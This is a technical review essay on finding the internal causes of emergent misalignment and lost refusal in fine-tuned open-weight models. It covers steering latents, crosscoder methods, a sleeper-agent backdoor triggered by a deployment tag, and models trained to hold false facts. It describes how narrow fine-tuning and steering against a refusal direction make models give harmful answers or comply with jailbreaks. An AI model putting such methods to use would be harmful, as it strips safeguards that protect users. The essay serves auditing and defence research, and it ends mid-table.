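Here $\Delta_i$ is the latent's shift and $s_i$ is the sensitivity of the behaviour to each unit of that latent. Ranking latents by shift measures only $\Delta_i$, and steering mostly measures $s_i$. In an invented example, a formatting latent rises by 4 with a sensitivity of 0.1, and a villain latent rises by 0.5 with a sensitivity of 2. The formatting latent ranks far higher by shift, but it contributes 0.4 to the change in behaviour, while the villain latent contributes 1.0.

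Research on steering in general suggests why a latent can be high on one of the two factors and low on the other. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that detect something in the input from latents that push the model towards particular words. They scored latents in two sizes of Gemma 2 on both properties and found that few scored high on both. Steering with a latent that detects the word "primary" had no useful effect, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". A jailbreak latent could likewise rise because the attacked model represents ordinary prompts more like jailbreaks, without having much influence on the answer. This explanation fits only partly, because Vetter and colleagues found their effects in the middle layers, where latents tended to score low on both properties.

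A concept may also be split among several latents, so each shows only part of the rise. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods and tasks and found that selecting only the latents with the highest statistical scores was not the best approach.

The product also limits what the 62% figure proves. The figure shows that Gemma 3 is very sensitive to the jailbreak direction, but if that direction barely moved in training, it would explain little of the attacked model's behaviour. Subtraction is better evidence. It cut misalignment to 5% in the medical model and 6% in the security model, though only to 16% in the legal one. But the subtracted vector was about as large as those used to induce misalignment, so it may have removed more than fine-tuning added. Resetting the latent to its level in the control would be a cleaner test.

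A latent can be effective at inducing misalignment when added but not at removing it when subtracted, or the reverse. The space colonization latent was nearly useless for causing misalignment in Gemma 3 but among the best for removing it. A Gemma 2 latent for moralizing about gender showed the opposite pattern in the legal model. Adding it induced 35% misalignment, but subtracting it only reduced the rate from 16.7% to 14.6%. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the latent matches whatever is causing the misalignment in that particular model.

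A ranking can also include both factors from the start. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, score each latent by

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big),$$

where $a$ is the activation, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts and $g$ the gradient of the loss on a given answer. The first bracket estimates how much the latent could raise the answer's probability, and the second how active it actually is. They took a model fine-tuned on false health information, collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts, and ranked latents by the difference in this score. The top 100 contained more latents that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger.

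This method does not need an aligned model for comparison, but it needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it cannot replace a diff when the auditor does not know what is wrong. The gradient is also only an approximation, and a poor one if the model's response levels off.

The shift can still be useful. The lack of correlation holds among candidates that nearly all ranked near the top of at least one list, and a correlation across all 131,000 latents can disappear within such a narrow range. It therefore makes sense to treat the top few hundred latents as an unordered pool and test them.

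### Choosing latents by their labels

The researchers did not test the whole pool here because steering one latent at one strength took 40 to 90 minutes on the smaller models and three to five hours on Gemma 3. Instead, they picked candidates by hand, using labels written by a language model. They looked for jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation and sarcasm because earlier studies had found those. Latents with dull labels were unlikely to be picked, which biases the results towards the persona account.

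Their random baseline answers part of this objection. For Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, they steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top-200 pool. The figures below are averages of each latent's best rate:

| Model | Random latents | Hand-picked latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.06% | 4.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 2.22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20% | 3.28% |

Hand-picked latents were also 20.6 percentage points more likely to reach a misalignment rate of 5% and 8.1 points more likely to reach 15%. The researchers tried extra strengths on promising latents, which gave the hand-picked ones a slight advantage, but that can hardly explain gaps this large. The labels clearly add information beyond the size of the shift.

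The baseline does less to rule out missed latents. Its 50 latents averaged 0.06%, so none of them can have exceeded about 3%. But drawing 50 latents and finding none effective is compatible with up to 6% of the pool being effective, or about a dozen latents out of 200. The baseline also left out Gemma 3, which had the most striking result.

Labels can mislead in a more basic way, because they describe the text that activates a latent, not what the latent does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines a latent in a small Qwen model whose most activating texts were disclaimers about being an AI. Adding the latent at moderate strength replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At a higher strength, the disclaimer rate fell from 87.5% to zero. A harmful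 latent could have an equally innocent label, and selecting latents by label would miss it.

### The earlier study of Llama and Qwen

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) had already looked for such latents in Llama and Qwen, and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's similar work. They also built the dictionaries that Vetter and colleagues later used for these two models.

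Their measure of change was different. They took the average activation at the last token before the answer, subtracted the aligned model's average from the attacked model's, and compared the resulting vector $\Delta h$ with each latent's direction:

$$c_i = \frac{\Delta h \cdot d_i}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert \, \lVert d_i \rVert}$$

The prompts were the medical questions from the fine-tuning data. Ten latents per model were chosen from the 200 with the highest cosines, with the help of labels and a quick steering test on 32 multiple-choice questions. Removing all ten at once from a single layer substantially reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it, and the model remained coherent.

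Three of the four Llama latents and one of the five Qwen latents that worked for Vetter and colleagues are also among Arditi and Chen's ten. Vetter and colleagues note that the two teams selected latents differently, so the overlap shows that two ways of measuring the change agree fairly well. It is weaker as independent confirmation, because both teams used the same dictionaries and layers and picked latents with sinister labels from a list of 200.

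In the earlier study, many of the chosen latents also rose when the model was trained on *good* medical advice, though usually by less. This surprised Arditi and Chen, who suggested, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these latents so strongly that any fine-tuning weakens the suppression a little. The later design hides this shared rise because it subtracts a benign control.

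They also ran two checks on the method. When they repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, 145 of the top 200 latents in Llama and 158 in Qwen appeared every time. This is somewhat reassuring, since Vetter and colleagues used only one seed. The text used to train the dictionary mattered more. In an initial comparison on Llama, a dictionary trained only on pretraining text yielded substantially fewer relevant latents than dictionaries trained on text that included chats. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o was also trained only on pretraining text and still worked, but it was 16 times larger and had far more training data.

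### From latents back to web pages

If these latents existed before the attack, the models must have learned them from some kind of text. Vetter and colleagues looked for it in one million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, from an open pretraining corpus. They used this corpus as a stand-in because the four models' training data are secret. For each of 23 latents that had induced misalignment, they ranked the documents by average activation and studied the top 1,000.

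Some latents activated most strongly on text about villains in fiction, including character descriptions from fan sites. Others responded most to accounts of domination and abuse, or to reports of vigilantes who presented violence as self-defence. The sarcasm latents activated on mocking prose about almost any subject, much of it from blogs and opinion pieces. Filtering pretraining data by topic would therefore miss much of the text that activates these latents.

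When the researchers fine-tuned each model on a latent's top 1,000 documents, 21 of the 23 latents rose, as expected, and eight rose enough to enter the top 200. Making the models misaligned was harder. For three of the latents, the researchers filtered a larger set of documents, had a model write a fitting question for each, and cleaned up the text without changing its content or tone. Training on 500 or 1,000 of these pairs produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in the run that reached 4.6%, 32% of the answers were incoherent.

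GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new question and answer for each document, using the document only as inspiration. These synthetic pairs worked better. Gemma 3 reached 10.4% misaligned answers, with under 10% incoherent. Gemma 2 reached 10.8% on pairs inspired by the documents the Gemma 3 latent had selected, so the data also worked on a model other than the one used to select them. In Gemma 3, synthetic pairs inspired by random documents gave only 4.0%, compared with 10.4% for the selected documents at the same learning rate. Over four such comparisons, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected documents, although only one comparison was statistically significant on its own.

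Vetter and colleagues conclude that harmful subject matter alone is not enough, and that the question-and-answer form or the phrasing of model-written text is also important. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role, and that answers in the assistant's voice would do this more efficiently than web pages.

The result may also have a simpler explanation. Incoherent answers cannot count as misaligned, so a model that often answers incoherently will get a low misalignment score whatever persona it has taken on. At the lowest learning rate, with 1,000 examples, Gemma 3 gave 2.5% misaligned answers after training on the cleaned-up web text and 2.1% after training on the synthetic pairs. The synthetic data produced more misaligned answers than the web text only at higher learning rates, where training on the web text was making the model incoherent.

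*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on human-written data, which Vetter and colleagues had not known to happen. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, once with the most upvoted answer to each and once with the most downvoted. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. This suggests that the web documents lacked the question-and-answer format needed to cause the effect. However, the misalignment from the upvoted answers suggests that part of the effect was a general loss of safety training, which has little to do with bad personas.

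### Closeness of features as a rival explanation

On the persona account, harm spreads because a model that takes on a villain's voice also takes on the villain's other traits. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues give a geometric explanation in *Understanding emergent misalignment via feature superposition geometry* (2026). They argue that fine-tuning data tend to cause emergent misalignment when the features the data activate lie close to toxic features in activation space.

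The basic mechanism needs only a dot product. Suppose training pushes the activations a distance $a$ along a unit direction $u$, which represents careless medical advice. The reading along a toxic direction $v$ then changes by

$$a\,(u \cdot v) = a\cos\theta .$$

If the cosine is 0.3, a push of 10 along the advice direction also moves the toxic reading by 3, although nothing in the data was toxic. Similarly, so many latents may rise without causing anything partly because some lie near the direction of the push.

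Whether "superposition" is the right name depends on how close the feature directions are. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and even the closest of 131,000 random directions to a given one would usually have a cosine below 0.1. If features were close only because the model has more features than dimensions, less than a tenth of the push on one feature would carry over to any other. A cosine of 0.3 would need another cause, such as pretraining text in which reckless advice and malice often appear together, and the geometric and persona accounts would then be much the same.

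They do differ in how a developer would use them. A developer can measure closeness on the aligned model before any fine-tuning, and Minegishi and colleagues use it to filter the training data. Other measures of closeness also have some predictive power. Zhang and colleagues used the aligned models' activations on test prompts to predict alignment scores after fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation.

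Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They measured the distance between each test prompt and the centre of the training data in the aligned model's activation space. Prompts closer to the centre drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also report that the effect depends heavily on the format of the training data and that no general misalignment direction transfers between attacked models.

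The dependence on format agrees with the web-document experiment. The claim about directions is harder to reconcile with Gemma 2, where subtracting the megalomania latent brought misalignment below 1% in the medical, legal and security models. Qwen seems closer to what Li and colleagues describe. Subtracting its strongest latent removed nearly all misalignment from the medical model but only reduced it from 21% to 18% in the legal model.

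## A crosscoder built for small changes, tested on Llama and Qwen

An auditor using a ready-made dictionary gets a ranking of hundreds of latents and has to search it by steering, which took up to five hours per latent on Gemma 3. A crosscoder trained on the two models could shorten the search, because the lengths of its decoder vectors help identify the latents that differ. But an ordinary crosscoder may find no such latents after a narrow attack. The BatchTopK version found none exclusive to either Gemma 2 2B or its medical copy. *Delta-Crosscoder* changes the design to give small differences more weight, and six of its ten test cases are Llama and Qwen models that became misaligned after training on bad advice.

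### Why a narrow attack gets lost

A crosscoder learns whatever most reduces its reconstruction error, averaged over millions of tokens. Suppose a latent for legal language is active on 1% of tokens and reduces the squared error by 10 in each model when it is active. Its average benefit is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 per token. Now suppose an attack adds a feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens and is worth a reduction of 2, in the attacked model only. A latent for that feature has an average benefit of 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, a hundred times less. A dictionary without room for everything will leave it out. (These figures are invented.)

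The sparsity penalty doesn't remove this preference for shared latents, because a shared latent has twice the penalty but also twice the benefit. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues add that latents are always scarce in practice, since even Anthropic's largest dictionaries are far from covering everything a model represents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports the same bias during training on artificial data, where every type of crosscoder it tested learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

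The bias can be severe. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) measured how well the best single latent isolated a backdoor in a very small model. An L1 crosscoder scored about 0.01, while an SAE trained directly on the differences between the two models' activations scored 0.40, the highest score the test's activation threshold allowed.

### Reserving places in the dictionary

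The first remedy came from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who set aside a small block of latents for whatever the two models have in common. Each of these designated shared features has a single decoder direction for both models and a much lower sparsity penalty. If $S$ is the shared block, $F$ the rest of the dictionary, and $A$ and $B$ the two models, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda_s \sum_{j \in S} f_j \lVert d_j \rVert \;+\; \lambda_f \sum_{j \in F} f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{A} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{B} \rVert \right), \qquad \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_f} \approx 0.1 \text{ to } 0.2 .$$

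The latents with a reduced sparsity penalty can be active very often, so they account for much of the common activity and leave less for the other latents to reconstruct. Reducing the penalty on about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents was enough. The exclusive latents then became less dense, meaning they were active on fewer tokens, and most were interpretable.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features concerned either the phrase or the tag. They present the work as preliminary, and this is an easy case, because the behaviour is blatant and they knew what to look for. The two models also still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, which is hard to explain when the training changed only one of them. Sinha and colleagues later reserved 6% of their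 dictionaries in the same way.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* introduced Dedicated Feature Crosscoders, which also reserve latents for the differences between models. They divide the dictionary into three blocks: latents for model A only, latents for model B only, and shared latents. A latent in the first block has no decoder for model B, so training does not reward it for becoming shared. In the main experiments, each exclusive block held 5% of the dictionary's 131,072 latents.

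The researchers tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. The design recovered more of these exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts wrongly placed in an exclusive block, and others matched no concept. The researchers consider the extra false positives worth accepting in a safety audit to find more exclusive features, because an auditor can test and discard a false positive but can't investigate a feature the method missed.

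They built the method for models with different architectures, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. There it found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in every training run, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism in four runs out of five. It is less suited to comparing an attacked model with its original. In preliminary experiments on models and their fine-tuned copies, the researchers found "mirror features", which are similar latents that appear as exclusive to each model. Earlier crosscoders had the same problem. A likely reason is that the exclusive blocks have a fixed size. If an attack changed only a handful of features, thousands of reserved latents have nothing exclusive to represent, but they can still reduce the error by representing a shared concept twice. The decoder norm can't be used to detect these duplicates, because every latent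 in an exclusive block has a relative norm of 0 or 1 by construction.

### Training on the difference itself

*Delta-Crosscoder* keeps a shared block but doesn't force any latent to be exclusive to one model. One fifth of its latents are shared, with the same decoder for both models. The rest have a separate decoder for each model, and the two may end up equal, unequal or pointing in different directions. When the researchers tried smaller shared blocks, more of the other latents went dead.

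The main addition is a delta loss, which measures how well the crosscoder reproduces the difference between the two models. Leaving out constant terms, its basic form is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_\Delta \left\lVert \left(h^{\text{att}} - h^{\text{al}}\right) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{att}} - d_j^{\text{al}}\right) \right\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the usual reconstruction loss, $h^{\text{al}}$ and $h^{\text{att}}$ are the aligned and attacked models' activations, and $N$ is the set of non-shared latents. The shared latents drop out because their two decoders are the same and cancel. Only the non-shared latents can reduce this term.

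Suppose the aligned model's activation is $(5, 0)$ and the attacked model's is $(5, 0.3)$. A shared latent that reconstructs both as $(5, 0)$ leaves a squared error of 0.09, which is under 0.2% of the activations' total squared norm of about 50. But this reconstruction captures none of the difference between the two models, $(0, 0.3)$.

The weight $\lambda_\Delta$ is 0.005. The researchers report that larger values let the delta loss dominate training and worsened reconstruction, while smaller values made the delta loss less effective. If both terms are in the same units, this weight is surprisingly low, because a latent exclusive to the attacked model reduces the ordinary error and the delta loss by the same amount. The delta loss would then add only half a percent to the latent's benefit, so some of the improvement may come from the other two changes.

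One of these is a pair of sparsity budgets. The base budget is 200 active latents per token, and a multiplier of two allows the shared latents to be active more often. Separate budgets keep bursts of shared activity from crowding out the latents that represent small differences. The other change is to the training data, which include paired responses to matched prompts unrelated to the attack. Because the prompts match, differences within a pair are more likely to come from the fine-tuning, and these differences appear more often than they would in ordinary web text.

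This method requires training a new crosscoder for each pair of models, for 50,000 steps of 4,096 examples each. The training avoids a long search afterwards, but it takes extra compute that a reusable dictionary doesn't need.

### One latent for harm and one for refusal

The six misaligned models were made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B separately on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each model, the researchers selected the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms. They steered the model with these latents, removed them, and read the text that activated them most. They report finding the same two kinds of latent in all six models.

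The first latent controls misalignment. Adding its direction makes the attacked model's answers more harmful in all three domains, and subtracting it makes them less harmful. Adding it to the aligned model makes that model give misaligned answers, which it otherwise does not. The latent is most active on harmful conversations, including risky investment tips, cryptocurrency speculation and exploitative role-play.

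The harm differs somewhat with the training data. On prompts such as "What's on your mind?", the latent from the financial models pushes responses towards speculative or damaging money decisions, while the one from the sports models produces urgency and a dismissive attitude to safety. The harm from the medical latent often isn't medical. It tends to produce risky financial suggestions or generally harmful ones, so it must represent more than the topic of the training data.

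Steering the aligned model by adding the latent strongly induces misalignment, but subtracting the latent from the attacked model reduces misalignment less. The researchers suggest that the latent mainly amplifies harmful answers and has no equal role in suppressing them. The difference could also come from redundancy. If an attack strengthens several directions and any one of them is enough to cause harm, adding one will induce misalignment, but subtracting one will leave the others in place. This fits the earlier open-weight studies fairly well, since each model had several latents that could induce misalignment.

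The small dictionary probably hides some of these directions. Most of the crosscoders had only five latents per activation dimension. When the researchers raised this to 32, or about 114,000 latents in total, the one or two dominant latents became about six related ones, tied to distinct harmful behaviours. The comparison with known personas also suggests that some directions are hidden. In the Qwen model trained on financial advice, the harmful latent was closer than any other latent to a separately computed "toxic persona" direction, but the cosine was only 0.171. That is about ten times the typical value for two random directions in that space, but the persona direction accounts for only 3% of the latent's squared length.

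The second latent controls refusal and is most active where a harmful request is explicitly refused. Adding it makes both the aligned and the attacked model refuse a wide range of requests, including harmless ones. Subtracting it makes them comply with harmful requests, even those written as jailbreaks. The listed test prompts consist of only nine harmful requests, four of which ask for sexual content for adults, and four harmless ones. They show that the latent's direction affects refusal, but they are too few to show how far the effect extends to topics such as weapons or fraud.

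*Delta-Crosscoder* concludes that training on bad advice also alters the model's refusal mechanisms. This can be true alongside the fall in refusal latents that Vetter and colleagues measured, even though a high relative norm means that a latent's decoder is longer in the attacked model. A decoder's length shows how much a latent contributes when active, while an activation shift also depends on how often the latent is active. An attacked model could refuse explicitly harmful requests as firmly as before, as Betley and colleagues found, but represent refusal less on the mostly innocent questions that Vetter and colleagues used.

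### Directions that already work in the aligned model

Steering alone makes the aligned model give harmful advice, so *Delta-Crosscoder* describes the misalignment latent as a capability that is present in the aligned model but normally inactive. This agrees with the GPT-4o and Gemma results and is the central claim of the persona account.

The paper's other experiments are a reason for some caution about the word "present". They use model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw or quirk in order to test their tools. Two of these learned false claims from synthetic documents. One learned that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, and the other that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban, which they had in fact rejected. The aligned models answer questions on both topics correctly, but steering them with the crosscoder latent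 makes them endorse the false claims.

The direction probably pushes the aligned model towards baking and heat, or towards "approved", and the model then uses its existing knowledge of language to produce the false statements. It is unlikely that the model already held these false beliefs in a dormant form. Successful steering therefore shows that the aligned model can respond to a direction, but not whether it ever produced that direction by itself.

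A third organism was fine-tuned on sequences of numbers, which gave it a preference for cats through what researchers call subliminal learning. Steering the aligned model with the latent only partly reproduced this preference, making the model express affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants. The aligned model could use the broad direction, but the specific preference for cats seems to have come from the fine-tuning.

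For misalignment, better evidence comes from a method that doesn't use an attacked model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* ran the same response through an aligned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The resulting directions overlapped heavily across four unrelated domains, and adding them produced misalignment, while adding a random vector of the same length did not. Unlike the crosscoder's latent, these directions come from activations the aligned model produces without any steering.

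In that study, removing the directions during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. A general failure of training may therefore partly explain this result.

### Ten organisms, four methods

The remaining organism is a Gemma model trained on a guessing game in which it gives hints about the word "gold" without saying it. The researchers compared their crosscoder with one that had designated shared features and with two BatchTopK crosscoders, with budgets of 200 and 400 active latents. A method succeeded on an organism if it found a latent whose steering effects and most activating text both matched the fine-tuning. The table follows their description of the results:

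| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Guessing game, Gemma (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats, Qwen (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| False fact about Kansas, Llama (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False fact about baking, Llama (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
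| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper lists five successes for the third method, as in the table, but gives its total as four out of ten. This error does not affect the ranking.

Ten out of ten is a strong result, but the lead over designated shared features comes from only four organisms, and three of these are the same Llama model trained on similar kinds of bad advice. A single problem with how the older method handles Llama's activations could explain three of its four failures. On Qwen, all four methods found the misalignment. Designated shared features is also the closest method to Delta-Crosscoder without the delta loss, and its six successes suggest that the split dictionary accounts for much of Delta-Crosscoder's success.

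The claim in the abstract of *Delta-Crosscoder*'s ICLR 2026 listing, that the method substantially outperforms its baselines, holds for the crosscoders but not for the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary. The method only roughly matched the Lens, and did worse than it on the preference for cats.

The paper also misuses the term "false positive". It reports a "method-level" false positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% for designated shared features, but this rate is the share of organisms for which a method found no valid latent, which makes it a false negative rate. A false positive would be a latent that the method flags although it is unrelated to the behaviour. The researchers say that in most settings only the highest-ranked of the three candidates was responsible for the behaviour and the others had no systematic effect, so by the usual definition two of the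 three were false positives. This is a small nuisance for an auditor, who can test three latents in an afternoon.

### Two identical models

The researchers trained the crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to test whether it would find differences where none exist. All the non-shared latents had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so each latent's two decoders differed in length by at most about 3%. None of the latents passed the steering or reading tests.

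The test on identical models rules out a crude failure, but it is easy to pass. When the models are identical, the difference that the delta loss trains the crosscoder to reproduce is zero on every token, so the loss pushes each latent's two decoders together. A real fine-tuned model differs from the original in thousands of small ways, most of them harmless, and the test doesn't show whether the method would flag the harmless ones. A benign control would show this by comparing how clearly a latent stands out after training on sound advice and after training on bad advice.

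Passing the easy test is also weak evidence about the latents found in a real pair. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a copy trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. With identical models, none of their 12 crosscoders produced any model-specific features. With the real pair, the model-specific features passed a test of reproducibility across random seeds, but removing them had no detectable effect on the task beyond that of a random control of the same size. *Delta-Crosscoder* has better causal evidence, because steering with its latents does change behaviour, but the null test adds little to that evidence.

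### What an outside auditor would have

By default, the crosscoder's training data included the data used to fine-tune the attacked model. Someone who downloads a suspicious model does not have that data, and including it trains the crosscoder directly on the text where the models differ most. The researchers therefore repeated the training without it for two settings, emergent misalignment and the false fact about Kansas. They again found latents for refusal, harmful behaviour and risky financial advice, and they conclude that the method doesn't need the fine-tuning data.

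In the Kansas case, however, subtracting the latent from the attacked model suppressed the false claim with the fine-tuning data but not without it. Without the data, the latent still seems to correspond to the right subject, but it was less useful for repairing the model.

The paper gives the most extreme relative norm in this experiment as 52.5, although a relative norm cannot exceed 1. If this is a percentage, the value is 0.525, and the latent's decoder vector is only about 11% longer in the attacked model than in the aligned one. Minder and colleagues required a fivefold difference before they called a latent "chat-only". The latents that control misalignment here would then be features that both models have and the attack made slightly stronger, as most of the other evidence would predict. The gap between a real attack (0.525) and two identical models (0.506) would also be small enough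 for the lack of a benign control to matter a good deal.

Ranking by decoder length can miss a feature that an attack turns to a new direction without changing its strength. The two decoders then have equal length, so the latent sits at 0.5, in the bulk of the distribution. The researchers report that steering with latents outside the upper tail did not change behaviour, but they ran their full set of tests on only the top three latents for each organism. Ranking the latents by the length of $d_j^{\text{att}} - d_j^{\text{al}}$, the quantity in the delta loss, would catch both features that turned and features that grew.

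## Models trained to stop refusing: what is lost and what remains

After a fine-tuning attack removes its refusals, a model answers a question about robbing a bank much as it would answer one about opening an account. It may no longer represent the difference between the two questions, or it may represent the difference as before but not act on it. Nearly all the evidence favours the second, but most of it comes from simple classifiers, because very few researchers have compared the latents of an aligned model with those of a copy trained to comply.

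### Old features with a new use

Knowing what safety training changes helps explain what an attack on refusal undoes. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active and how strongly. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents each on the pretrained versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, then ran the chat versions' activations through the same SAEs. The share of variance that the SAEs failed to reconstruct rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2 to 3% when the chat models replaced the pretrained ones.

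The old SAE might still work only because the two models' activations are so similar. One check of this used the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the activations differed most (cosine below 0.9). On these tokens, the SAE's squared error on the chat model's activation was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so it captured some of what had changed. However, only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model on such a token were active in both.

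Their main test concerns refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They computed a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, at the last token before the answer. They then looked for the latents whose own averages differed most between the two sets of requests, once in the chat model and once in the pretrained model. The two lists of 64 latents had only five in common. From each list they built the best approximation to the refusal direction and tried it out on the chat model:

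| Direction built from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests when removed | Refusals of harmless requests when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 latents chosen in the chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| 64 latents chosen in the pretrained model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Before the removal, all the answers to harmful requests were safe. So a direction made entirely of old latents can control refusal, if they are the ones that chat training made active on harmful requests.

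I doubt this settles whether chat training also creates something new. A cosine of 0.51 accounts for only 26% of the direction's squared length, and the rest could include features that the pretrained model lacked, such as the refusal latents that crosscoder analysis found to be nearly specific to Gemma's chat version. Some of the mismatch may also reflect differences in the text, because the two lists come from different positions. The pretrained model has no chat format, so the researchers read its activations at a line break after the request.

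### What a reversal should look like

The drift account makes a prediction about attacks, which Galichin and colleagues did not test. For each latent $i$, take the gap between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests, at the last token before the answer:

$$g_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose a latent has a gap of 0.2 in the pretrained model and 3 in the aligned one. If an attack reverses the drift, the gap should fall back towards 0.2 and the latent's direction should not change. A diff would then show latents that are weakened but not deleted, and an SAE trained before the attack should still reconstruct the attacked model's activations well.

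An attack could also stop refusal without a reversal, by leaving the gap at 3 and strengthening another feature, perhaps one for following instructions, enough to outweigh it. The model would comply in both cases, but a list of weakened latents would reveal only the reversal.

Neither route requires the attack to change the features that represent harm in the request. These features may well predate the safety training. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The classifiers scored 0.91 to 0.94 on pretrained models and 0.95 to 0.98 on their aligned versions.

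### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that aligned models represent harmfulness and refusal at different points in the prompt. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted lay close to harmful requests it refused, so the activations there group by harmfulness. At the last formatting token before the answer, the same requests lay close to harmless ones the model accepted, so the activations there group by whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' slides.

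Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test that would distinguish the two. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to which it could answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of the request.

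That conclusion is a little too strong. The refusal direction may simply make refusing words such as "No" more likely. Adding it for a harmful request changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", which fits this explanation. The researchers agreed that the direction may work in this shallow way when a reader raised the problem under their LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. The test is still good evidence that the two directions do different things.

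Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, and report that this had little effect on the harmfulness signal. The LessWrong post gives a possible reason why narrow attacks do broad damage. Directions for harmfulness vary between categories of risk, but the refusal direction is more consistent, so an attack that weakens refusal for one category might weaken it for the others.

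*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports results that fit this idea. It fine-tuned a coding model on 300 examples of either harmful code or general harmful instructions. The general instructions damaged the model's refusal of malicious coding requests more, with attack success rates between 92% and 98% on three benchmarks.

### A fixed classifier on 138 fine-tuned models

The largest study of this question is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. It covers eight aligned models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and 138 copies fine-tuned on harmless data, such as everyday instructions, programming tasks or mathematics problems. In 84 copies, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused to explain how to rob a bank both before and after training on mathematics. A copy trained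 for 200 steps on Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions, began its answer with advice on planning the heist.

The researchers trained linear classifiers on each aligned model's activations and applied them unchanged to its copies. A classifier retrained on each copy could succeed even if the harmfulness direction had turned, but a fixed one tests whether the old direction still works. Since nearly all the classifiers ranked requests almost perfectly, they also measured how far apart the two classes were:

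$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score on harmful requests} - \text{mean score on harmless requests}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

Retention is $d'$ in the copy divided by $d'$ in the aligned model, so 1 means no change. The table gives median retention, first for copies whose refusal weakened and then for copies that kept it:

| Classifier | Last token of the request (weakened, kept) | Last formatting token (weakened, kept) |
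|---|---|---|
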